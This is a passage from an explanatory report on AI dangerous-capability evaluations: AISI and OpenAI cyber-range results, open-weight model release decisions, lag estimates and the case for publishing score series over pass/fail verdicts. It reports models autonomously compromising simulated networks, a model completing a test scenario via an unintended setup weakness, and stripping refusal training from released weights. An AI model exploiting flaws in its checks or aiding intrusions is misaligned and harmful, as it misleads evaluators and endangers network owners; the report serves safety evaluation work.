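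The steps also aren't equal units, since one may take minutes and another many hours. OpenAI similarly called the milestones in its July 2025 tests only a rough measure of progress, and it left out some necessary ones because it couldn't detect them reliably. Still, the milestones showed that ChatGPT agent and its predecessors rarely got beyond the early stages of Online Retailer without help.

AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack involving industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done. With only ten attempts per version, the newer version's rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but success on both networks makes a real improvement more likely. AISI observed that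 capability can rise noticeably without a new model release. A developer that reconsiders its verdict only when it releases a new model could miss such a change.

Step counts also depend on a cutoff, the number of tokens the researchers allow. The Decoder reports that in AISI's results, the curves for older models such as GPT-4o flatten early, while those for the newest models climb steeply past one million tokens. AISI stopped at 100 million tokens and expected the best models to do better with more. A small token budget would therefore make the newer models look closer to the older ones than they are.

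In these attempts, the models faced no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. They also started with access to the network. Finishing The Last Ones shows that a model can take over a small, weakly defended network, which is much less than Critical requires.

### When the test changes

OpenAI's cyber scores don't form a continuous series, because the company keeps replacing its tests. Before testing ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it rebuilt its capture-the-flag collection by adding recent challenges and removing trivial ones. Models scored roughly 30% to 50% lower on the new collection. Suppose that drop is proportional, and one model scored 60% on the old collection. A better successor that would have scored 75% on the old collection would score 38% to 53% on the new one, so the published scores would fall even though capability had risen.

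OpenAI warned readers not to compare the scores with those in earlier system cards, and reran o3 and o4-mini on the new challenges. These reruns let it see that ChatGPT agent had hardly improved on those models. But they link the new scores to the old ones only for models tested on both sets of challenges.

OpenAI added scenarios to Cyber Range in August 2025, November 2025 and February 2026. By February it had also stopped reporting results on the high school and college challenges because the models had become too good at them.

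Repairs to a test can change a score as well. GPT-5.3-Codex first completed one of the hardest Cyber Range scenarios by using an unintended weakness in the test setup. OpenAI described this approach as realistic but fixed the weakness, and the model then failed the scenario. Counting the original success would have raised its Cyber Range score from 80% to 87%.

### Zero Energy

AISI expected that networks without defenses would soon stop distinguishing between the best models, so it built harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports results on the hardest so far. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has much stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in.

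Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of successful runs, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the typical times and costs.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successful run | No successful run |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
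| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's eleven runs exclude a twelfth that an infrastructure problem cut short.

The success rate rose from zero with Sol to 100% with the first Astra. This difference is far too large to be chance, unlike the three successes on The Last Ones. But a success rate of zero doesn't show whether Sol stopped at the first obstacle or the last, so we can't tell how large the underlying improvement was.

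Between the two Astra models, the success rate and the Critical verdict stayed the same, but the typical time fell by almost two-thirds and the cost by about 60%. Time and cost remain useful after every model passes, as long as testers keep reporting them. They can also mislead. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra needed "just over five hours", but that was its fastest run and took about a third of the median time.

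AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to stay difficult "for much longer", as quoted in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report, adds that cyber progress in 2026 was faster than AISI forecast, even though the institute kept raising its forecasts. The forecasters had time horizons and step counts to work with, so their surprise can't come only from relying on pass/fail labels. AISI also thought that the models' behavior, which included forming hypotheses and building their own tools, supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached Critical.

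The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had helped review the network's security, went further, titling its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). But its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

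The test made the task easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no human or AI team responded to the intrusion. One of Windows' main protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and had none of the cloud services that most organizations use. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. But AISI called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted by The Jakarta Post. Better tools, larger budgets or a human partner could improve the results.

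AISI plans to correct the mistake in the next version, strengthen the separation between parts of the network, and test models from both outside and inside it. Later models will face a different and probably harder task. AISI would have to rerun the two Astra models on the new version to compare them with later ones.

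## Open-weight models, most of which carry no verdict

OpenAI keeps the weights (trained parameters) of its Astra models private, so after the Critical verdict it could still filter requests, ban users or withdraw the models. The developer of an open-weight model gives up these options, because anyone can download the weights, run the model privately and modify it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access, which a developer permanently loses by publishing the weights. The model is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but people with the weights can often remove that training easily.

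A mistaken verdict is therefore harder to fix for an open-weight model. If Anthropic had wrongly cleared Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could have added the ASL-3 safeguards a month later. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall the model once it is released, and a verdict of "below the threshold" is in effect the decision to release it.

A precautionary designation is also harder to use for open-weight models. If a developer can't rule out that a hosted model is dangerous, it can still release the model behind stronger safeguards. Most of those safeguards stop working once the weights are released, so the developer of an open-weight model has to either publish despite the doubt or hold the weights back.

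### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

On August 5, 2025, less than three weeks after treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology, OpenAI released an open-weight model called gpt-oss. Before the release, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. They trained it further so that it stopped refusing requests and got better at biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed the attacker had technical skill and more than a million dollars' worth of computing, but not the means to build such a model from scratch. They wanted to know how the altered model compared with existing ones and how much its scores could rise with further effort.

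| Tests | Compared with | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | o3 | One point better on one test, worse on three |
| SecureBio's four biology tests | o3 | About the same on average |
| SecureBio's four biology tests | DeepSeek R1 with web browsing | About 3 to 5 points better |
| Hacking challenges and simulated networks | o3 | No better on any |

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so Wallace and colleagues took these results as evidence that gpt-oss was below High too. They concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but didn't substantially advance them. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

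The researchers measured the altered gpt-oss against o3 rather than the High threshold, so the study doesn't show how far below High it was. On SecureBio's tests it scored about level with o3, so by that measure it was no further below High than o3 was, and OpenAI never quantified o3's distance. If o3 belonged in the middle zone, as its scores suggest, the altered gpt-oss did too. The researchers also didn't compare it with ChatGPT agent, the one model OpenAI was treating as High.

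The comparison with other open models is a better argument for the release. On most of the biology tests, some open-weight model already scored as well as the unaltered gpt-oss, or nearly so. Wallace and colleagues hadn't given those other models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overstated what gpt-oss added. They may also have underestimated gpt-oss, since they had limited training data and used simple tools.

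But comparing each release only with what is already available misses how small gains add up, as OpenAI had pointed out in July when it treated ChatGPT agent as High. Wallace and colleagues likewise warned that a series of releases could reach High or Critical "even without any clear step change improvements", and they recommended judging absolute danger as well as the increase from each release.

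### Releases without a verdict

Few open-weight developers have published anything comparable to the gpt-oss study. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 list, six developers had no human uplift trial. Three of them, DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI, had released open-weight models. The others were OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, so a lack of trials doesn't distinguish open developers from closed ones. Unlike the three open-weight developers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both written thresholds and published verdicts on whether their models met them.

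Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, thought it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Z.ai reported no results on cyber capabilities or safeguards. The assessment is dated July 8, three weeks after the weights became public, so it could inform defenders but not the release decision.

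The next major Chinese release went in a better order, with government testing before the weights were published. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results from the days in between. The model helped with exploit development and offensive operations without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Moonshot later published the weights. The governments had supplied measurements, which would become a verdict only if someone compared them with a threshold.

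Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. Citing dual-use risks, it gave access first to selected security partners and then more widely, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is Z.ai's own account, since its staff co-wrote the source, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), with the Beijing-based group Concordia AI. The framework sorts models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release, and a red zone for no release. GLM-5.3's release resembles the yellow zone's, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues don't say which zone the model was in.

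Tse and colleagues also write that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. Without such a threshold, a developer can't give a pass/fail verdict. Tse and colleagues want these thresholds to be lower than those for closed models, because a developer can't control who uses the weights or what they do with them.

### How far open models lag behind

Several organizations have estimated how long open models take to match closed ones. They find the first closed model to perform about as well as the best open model and count the months between the two releases.

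| Source | Skill | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Cyber | Through most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | July 2026 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

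Epoch AI bases its general figures on the ECI. Its October cyber estimate, from *Open-weight models*, is for GLM-5.3. The CAISI lags are based on CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.2 in general capability and Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber capability.

AISI gives a range because GLM-5.2 did better on short tasks than on long ones. It matched the best models released four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks, but on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the simulated attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and hadn't been the best model even when it came out.

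A pass/fail measure would have made the lag look shorter. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. If one success counts as a pass, Kimi K3 was only about three months behind Claude Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts, and The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on exploit development.

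The general estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to the four-month estimate, the real lag would be nearly eight months. However, according to the same analysis, private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that may degrade their performance.

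CAISI found a similar pattern for GLM-5.2. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, the model scored 91.4%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, it scored 41.7%, while Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Part of the contrast may arise because GPQA is nearly too easy for both models.

A lag in months has one advantage over a gap in points. It depends only on which closed model first matched the open one, so on any single test, rescaling the scores doesn't change the lag as long as the models stay in the same order. The gap in points can change. In October 2025, Epoch AI put it at around seven points, similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5, but in the table that accompanies its 2026 estimate, o3 and GPT-5 are only 2.7 points apart. Epoch recalculates the whole index as new scores come in, so the seven points of 2025 and the eight points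 of 2026 aren't on the same scale.

### Adding the lag to a verdict

If open models take four to seven months to catch up with closed ones, readers can use a closed model's verdict to estimate when an open model might reach similar scores.

| Closed model and verdict | Date | Four months later | Seven months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, ASL-3 | May 2025 | September 2025 | December 2025 |
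| ChatGPT agent, High in biology | July 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, High in cyber | February 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Critical in cyber | September 2026 | January 2027 | April 2027 |

AISI found that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on one kind of cyber test, short hacking tasks, at all four levels of difficulty. OpenAI had announced GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber and put extra safeguards around it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a little over four months later, and anyone who relied on developers' verdicts would not have known that its scores were similar.

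The dates for Critical are much less certain. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the possible goals on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview, which is less capable than Astra, reached 57.2%.

In biology, both ranges of dates have passed, but none of the lag estimates covers biology. AISI says its cyber results don't support inferences about other capabilities. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions and measured how often it answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the US models did. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compares how often 52 models refuse dangerous biology questions. The most cautious refused almost all of them, and no open-weight model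 refused nearly as many. These results show that open models are more likely to answer such questions, but not how good the answers are.

The limited evidence on capability suggests that the lag in biology isn't much longer. The altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests less than four months after o3's release. In Reflection AI's comparison, GLM-5.2 also scored far above the experts on the second edition of the VCT. But gpt-oss is a single case from a company that also had o3, and Reflection's figures don't show when a closed model first reached the same score.

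Open models could lag closed ones by less time in biology than in cyber, because much of ChatGPT agent's advantage over o3 came from searching and using tools, and people can connect an open model to similar tools. The lag could also be longer, because developers can remove hazardous biology from the training data, which Tse and colleagues consider one of the most durable defenses. OpenAI tried a mild version of this with gpt-oss by roughly halving several biology datasets, and saw no clear effect on its scores. SecureBio could probably measure the lag, because it already gives the same tests to open and closed models. It found in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the original VCT, so it could count the months until an open model matches that score.

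The average lag can also be misleading when the model with the verdict isn't the best closed model. Claude Opus 4 scored 143.4 on the ECI, below o3's 147.3. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B scored 145.8 when it came out in July 2025, two months after Opus 4. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and the ECI measures general ability rather than biology. Still, within weeks of the ASL-3 activation, Opus 4's strength on long biological tasks may have been all that separated it from an open model.

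Matching scores wouldn't prove that an open model is dangerous either, because OpenAI gave its High verdicts as a precaution. The open model's danger would be just as uncertain, but it would lack the safeguards.

### "Safe now, dangerous later"

Someone can support releasing today's open models and still expect a future one to be too dangerous to release. Wallace and colleagues held a version of this view. They supported the release of gpt-oss, but thought that even small open models could reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. Acting on this view requires some idea of how soon that could happen.

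A pass/fail verdict shows only whether a model was above or below a threshold on a given date. In August 2025, the public learned that gpt-oss was below OpenAI's High capability threshold on the day of its release. The verdict didn't show how far below the threshold the model was, or whether someone could later push it over with better tools.

With a series of scores, people can estimate how far an open-weight model is behind another model and a range of dates when open models might catch up. In Epoch AI's table, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, 4.3 points below the 155.9 scored by GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model treated as High in cyber. The estimate of when an open model would close that gap depends on which earlier model the trend starts from.

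| Start of the trend | ECI score | Gain by April 2026 | Projected date for 155.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version | 142.2 | 9.4 points | Mid-September 2026 |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 version | 145.8 | 5.8 points | Early November 2026 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, December 2025 | 146.5 | 5.1 points | Mid-August 2026 |

A straight-line forecast made in April would therefore have given a range of nearly three months. That range would still have been too late for short hacking tasks, where GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.3-Codex in June. A general index is a poor substitute for a series of cyber scores, and the straight line assumes that each point takes equally long to gain. The range of dates is also too narrow, because Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 alone runs from 148.4 to 159.3. Some of that uncertainty is common to all the models, so comparisons between them are more precise than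 Epoch's range suggests, though by an unknown amount.

With even a rough forecast like this, defenders would know to prepare in the summer rather than wait for an announcement that might never come. A developer would also know how much room it has left before it publishes a model it can't withdraw.

Open models would reach a lower threshold sooner, but Tse and colleagues don't say how much lower it should be. If it were lower by the average gap between open and closed models, the best open model would reach its threshold at about the same time as the best closed model reached the ordinary one, and the lag would give no extra time. They would also let the threshold depend on how well society can withstand the harm, for example through better screening of DNA orders. An open model could then cross the threshold without any change in its scores, and a bare verdict wouldn't show whether the scores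 or the threshold had changed.

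## The case for yes-or-no verdicts and the case for publishing the scores

In July 2025, Fortune ran the headline *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* (Nolan, 2025), although OpenAI had only been unable to rule that ability out. Nolan quoted OpenAI's phrase "precautionary approach" and reported the lack of definitive evidence, but several paragraphs down. Near the top, she wrote that the High classification means the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. That is how OpenAI defines the threshold, but it hadn't found that the agent met it.

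Semafor wrote in its headline that the model "raises" the risk of bioterror, but in its first sentence that the model "might raise" the risk. The article also included OpenAI's wording about "treating" the model as High.

OpenAI's staff contributed to the stronger reading. Nolan quotes Boaz Barak, a member of its technical staff, on the idea that models only repeat what people could find by searching: "That may have been true in 2024 but is definitely not true today." Barak added that OpenAI couldn't say for sure whether the model would enable a novice, but a reader could easily take his first remark to mean an abrupt change within a year.

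Other writers reported the verdicts as precautions. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, presented ASL-3 as preparation rather than a discovery about Claude Opus 4. Teran, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised OpenAI for choosing High "even without definitive evidence of risk". But Teran also called the agent "a significant leap forward" in AI capabilities generally, while OpenAI had described it as an incremental improvement.

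These four articles show that a headline can leave out the precaution described in the system card. They don't show what the public believed, because many people never saw the articles and some who did also read beyond the headline. The articles are also mostly about whether a model is dangerous, not how quickly it became dangerous. A survey experiment could directly test what people believe about the speed of the change. Researchers would show some people only the verdict and others only the scores, then ask both groups how much the new model had improved on the last one.

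### What a verdict does that a score can't

A developer has to decide on safeguards, much as a doctor has to decide on treatment, and that decision still has to be made after the rising scores are plotted on a graph. Some safeguards can be partly relaxed or tightened, and Anthropic planned in 2024 to adjust its protections for vetted users with a legitimate need. But someone still has to decide whether the classifiers will be running on release day.

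A line fixed in advance also makes it harder for a company to rationalize a release. With only a series of scores, managers who want to ship can call the latest one acceptable. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) want evaluators to decide which scores would count as worrying before they run a test, because this promotes impartiality. They note that developers usually write their safety reports on aggressive commercial schedules.

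The other strong argument for a fixed line is that small gains add up. OpenAI used it to justify its High verdict, and Anthropic described the same problem in the Opus 4 system card as a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes mask the crossing of an important threshold. Anthropic was writing about its creative biology test, not its decision to activate ASL-3. It had no clear passing score for that test, so it compared Opus 4 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that they scored similarly. It treated this as only weak evidence that Opus 4 was below the next threshold, ASL-4, because a developer can repeat the same reasoning with every new model.

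Later scores on the same test show how this could happen.

| Model | Creative biology score | Gain on the model above | Gain on Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.41 | | |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.488 | 0.038 | 0.078 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.524 | 0.036 | 0.114 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.603 | 0.079 | 0.193 |

Each change in score from one model to the next is smaller than the ±0.08 margin Anthropic gave for Opus 4. A company that asked only whether each model was clearly better than its predecessor could have answered "no" four times in a row while the score rose by almost half.

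The last column shows the problem without any cutoff, so a good series of scores would also guard against overlooking a large gain that builds up in small steps. But unlike a cutoff, a series doesn't oblige anyone to act when the total gain gets large. A cutoff requires someone to say where to put it, and Anthropic couldn't do that for this test.

A verdict also causes a real change in a model's safeguards. Anthropic sent its models tens of thousands of requests that clearly broke its rules, on subjects from cyberattacks to bioweapons. Without the ASL-3 safeguards, Opus 4 answered 98.43% of them harmlessly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored slightly higher, at 98.96%, partly because Opus 4 was more capable at biological tasks. With the safeguards, Opus 4's figure rose to 98.76%. When Anthropic re-ran the biology-related requests, the safeguards blocked every harmful response.

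So the label went up when Anthropic made the product harder to misuse. Someone who reads ASL-3 as a measure of danger to the public could get even the direction of the change wrong. The label describes how much protection Anthropic thinks the model might need, while the public faces the danger that remains with that protection in place.

### The trouble with publishing only the verdict

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company may release a model under a higher standard without being sure the model needs it. This is a sensible rule, but the label alone doesn't show that the company was unsure or how far the model was from the threshold, so a journalist can easily report the precaution as a finding that the model crossed it.

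A company that publishes only a verdict can also change what the verdict means. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that comes with that label, calling the change a minor revision to a footnote. The old version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the potential model thieves it was meant to stop. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

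An AI safety researcher objected that the exclusion now covered any employee with access to systems that process the model's weights, which might be a large share of the technical staff. He suspected that Anthropic had changed the standard because it couldn't meet the old one, though he listed several ways it might have complied all along. Anthropic argued that theft of the model adds little to the danger from amateurs seeking biological weapons. He replied that people might steal the model for other reasons and that it could then spread widely.

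A journalist raised a different complaint, arguing that Anthropic had dropped its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic first answered that the 2023 policy was outdated because an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that its current policy does define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. The journalist accepted this but pointed out that the original promise also covered the tests that would give warning of ASL-4.

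Anthropic's second answer seems mostly right. It added a threshold for help to state weapons programs in March 2025, and the Opus 4 card reports several tests for it. The security complaint is harder to dismiss, mainly because the timing makes it impossible for an outsider to tell whether Anthropic corrected an unreasonable requirement or removed one it was about to fail.

Neither change altered the capability threshold that Opus 4 might have crossed, so publishing the model's scores wouldn't have revealed either change. Readers found out because Anthropic keeps a public history of its policy, with a marked-up copy of the changes. As of May 2026, the history listed eight versions, four of them from that year. Anyone publishing a verdict should therefore say which version of the policy it is based on.

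### What a fuller report would contain

To let outsiders see gradual growth, a developer would have to run the same tests on each new model and on at least one older model. With each score, it would have to publish an uncertainty interval, the results of people who took the same test, and how far the score is from the one that would rule the danger out and the one that would rule it in. It would also have to explain how the evidence led to the verdict.

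McCaslin and colleagues turned much of this into a checklist called STREAM, with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria, in six groups, cover the threat, how the test was built and graded, how testers got the model's best performance, the results, the human or other baseline, and how the results were interpreted. A report earns one point for fully satisfying a criterion and half a point for meeting only the minimum.

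Several criteria cover information that a verdict hides. For full credit, a developer has to state which scores would indicate that a capability is present or absent, and whether it chose them before running the test. It also has to give confidence intervals and the number of runs. If it compares a model with experts, it has to describe who they were, how it recruited them and how much time they had. It should also predict how the next models will do and report any notable disagreement about the results.

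STREAM covers only benchmarks in chemistry and biology, so it leaves out trials with human participants and expert red-teaming, which supplied much of the evidence on Opus 4. It also grades only the reporting, so a developer could score well by describing a bad test in great detail. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

None of the checklist's criteria requires a developer to re-run a test on older models, which would help show whether progress is gradual or sudden. Following the checklist would produce much better snapshots of each model, but outsiders could compare them only if the developer also kept the test the same. McCaslin and colleagues warn that using other models as the comparison can have a "ratcheting" effect, in which gradual increases go unnoticed. This is a reason to report a human baseline alongside the older model's score.

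Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had all helped write the STREAM standard, applied it to three reports from the spring of 2025 in their paper *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* The companies had published these reports before STREAM existed. For each test, the paper counted how many of the applicable criteria the report met at least partially. The Opus 4 card met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report at most 5 of 19. OpenAI's o3 card met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

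For 16 of the 23 STREAM criteria, at least one company had fully or partly complied, so the companies could improve a lot by copying one another. But no report included an example question from any test, a full account of how testers prompted the model, or a statement of what results would have led to a different conclusion. Anthropic did publish a threshold for many individual tests, but Reed and colleagues wanted to know how the results would combine. They asked for an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk than expected, not a rigid formula.

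Their audit also contains an example of published scores that hid progress. OpenAI gave o3 a version of the VCT in which a model picks one right answer, and reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1. SecureBio later ran the harder multiple-select format and got 44% for o3 and 35% for o1.

Leaving out a baseline can mislead just as badly. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Geminis, showing that it did somewhat better on six tests. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. On the VCT, though, the experts had taken a harder format than the model.

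### What developers have to publish

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has provided for Risk Reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models. In April, the company let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold it accountable, request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. This should make the reasons for a verdict easier to check. But risk depends on safeguards as well as capability. If the safeguards improve faster than the models, the reported risk will fall while the models keep getting better at biology, so the reports can't replace a series of test scores.

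The law gives developers similar discretion. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models, but the public may get only a summary. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, with redactions allowed for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety. Neither the code nor SB 53 requires a fixed set of tests that would make reports on different models comparable.

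The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *AI System Disclosures* argues that disclosure at a company's discretion is less useful than standard, regular disclosure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company 75% for its commitments to share results, but says the criteria for redacting information should be set in advance to limit the company's discretion.

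The same company's framework suggests that the documentation could list tasks the model "robustly fails to complete" and would have to complete for a higher risk rating. This idea deserves wider use, because such a list shows how far the model is from the higher rating without requiring a numerical scale. If the next model completes two of five listed tasks, readers can see that something has changed even without a score.

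### Objections to publishing the scores

Some results could help an attacker, so Anthropic withholds certain thresholds and results. It publishes nothing from the nuclear and radiological tests that the US National Nuclear Security Administration has run on its models since February 2024. Anthropic doesn't see all of those results, because the agency gives it only high-level metrics and guidance. For Opus 4, Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American AI institutes.

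The threshold covers four kinds of weapon but the published scores cover only one, so the public wouldn't learn anything about nuclear weapons from more detail about biology. For details that must stay secret, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Anthropic already shares its complete assessment with outside testers, so it would mainly have to add the statement.

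The argument that publication could help attackers is weaker when only a score is published. An attacker learns little about making a pathogen from the number 0.83. A ranking of models might help someone choose the most useful one, but they could also learn which model to try from a High label. The case for secrecy is much stronger for questions, answers, detailed rubrics and the steps at which a model fails.

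A second objection is that companies will train for any test that becomes the standard. On ordinary benchmarks they want high scores, and McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that some have tried many variants of a model to do well. On a danger test, a company would prefer a low score, and it could get one without falsifying anything, by prompting the model carelessly or testing only a version that refuses many of the questions. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests as a warning of what can happen when a company reports on its own product.

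Scores can also rise without any gain in the ability being tested. On some computational biology tasks, Anthropic found that its models could score very high by looking up the answer in the literature or remembering it from training, although the test was supposed to measure analysis of something new. The longer a fixed test is in use, the more its answers will leak into the literature and training data. Keeping the questions private helps, and so does replacing them a few at a time while running the old and new sets on the same models.

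These are good reasons to distrust a score, but a verdict based on the same tests has the same flaws, and publishing only the verdict makes them harder to notice.

The objection about false precision is stronger. Anthropic's early policy required a safety buffer between a tested model and the threshold, equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish such a buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale at the time. If Anthropic couldn't measure the distance to its own threshold, a score published to two decimal places could give outsiders too much confidence.

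The published scores also aren't always the ones behind the decision. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4 during training and, to be cautious, showed its leaders the scores achieved by any of them. The card mostly gives the released model's results. A fuller report would include both sets of scores in the table. It should also give an interval for each score or state that the interval is unknown.

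Saturation is a reason to add harder tests, but not to stop reporting the old ones immediately. A developer that drops a test should publish a final round of results for the same models on both the old test and its replacement.

### Half a page on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published enough information in May 2025 to fill most of such a report. The next table covers six of the tests for ASL-3, with distances calculated by subtraction from Anthropic's figures.

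| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Human comparison | Distance from Anthropic's lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition trial | 1.53× | 2.53× | Internet-only group scored 25% | 0.27 below the lower line (2.8×); upper line (5×) out of reach on this test |
| Virology task 1 | In a chart only | 0.83 | None given | 0.33 above rule-out line; 0.03 above rule-in line |
| Virology task 2 | In a chart only | 0.720 | None given | 0.22 above rule-out line; 0.08 below rule-in line |
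| VCT | In a chart only | In a chart only | Experts averaged 22.1% | Above rule-out line; no rule-in line |
| Weapons knowledge | 18 of 33 | 17 of 33 | Counts answers better than experts' | 10 questions below the line |
| LAB-Bench, four parts | In a chart only | Human level on three parts | Human level is the line | One part short |

Anthropic has not found that Opus 4 has reached the CBRN-3 threshold but cannot rule it out, so it applies ASL-3 as a precaution under version 2.2 of its policy. Opus 4 did much better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on planning and long virology tasks, and outside experts found it more concerning. However, every participant in the acquisition trial made at least one critical error, and the model did no better on weapons knowledge. The trial had 8 to 10 people per group, and the true uplift could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8× to 3.6×, or wider, depending on what Anthropic's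 "±" means. The virology scores have no published intervals. Anthropic has also not published its nuclear and radiological results, some biological thresholds, or how close to 2.8× a model may come before Anthropic stops ruling the danger out.

A reader of this half page would learn that the verdict was a precaution and that the tests gave conflicting results. They would also learn that the LAB-Bench result depended on one part, figure interpretation, where Anthropic found Opus 4 substantially below the human level. Anthropic's rule for that test required human-level results on all four parts, so a model could improve a great deal on the other three without meeting the threshold.

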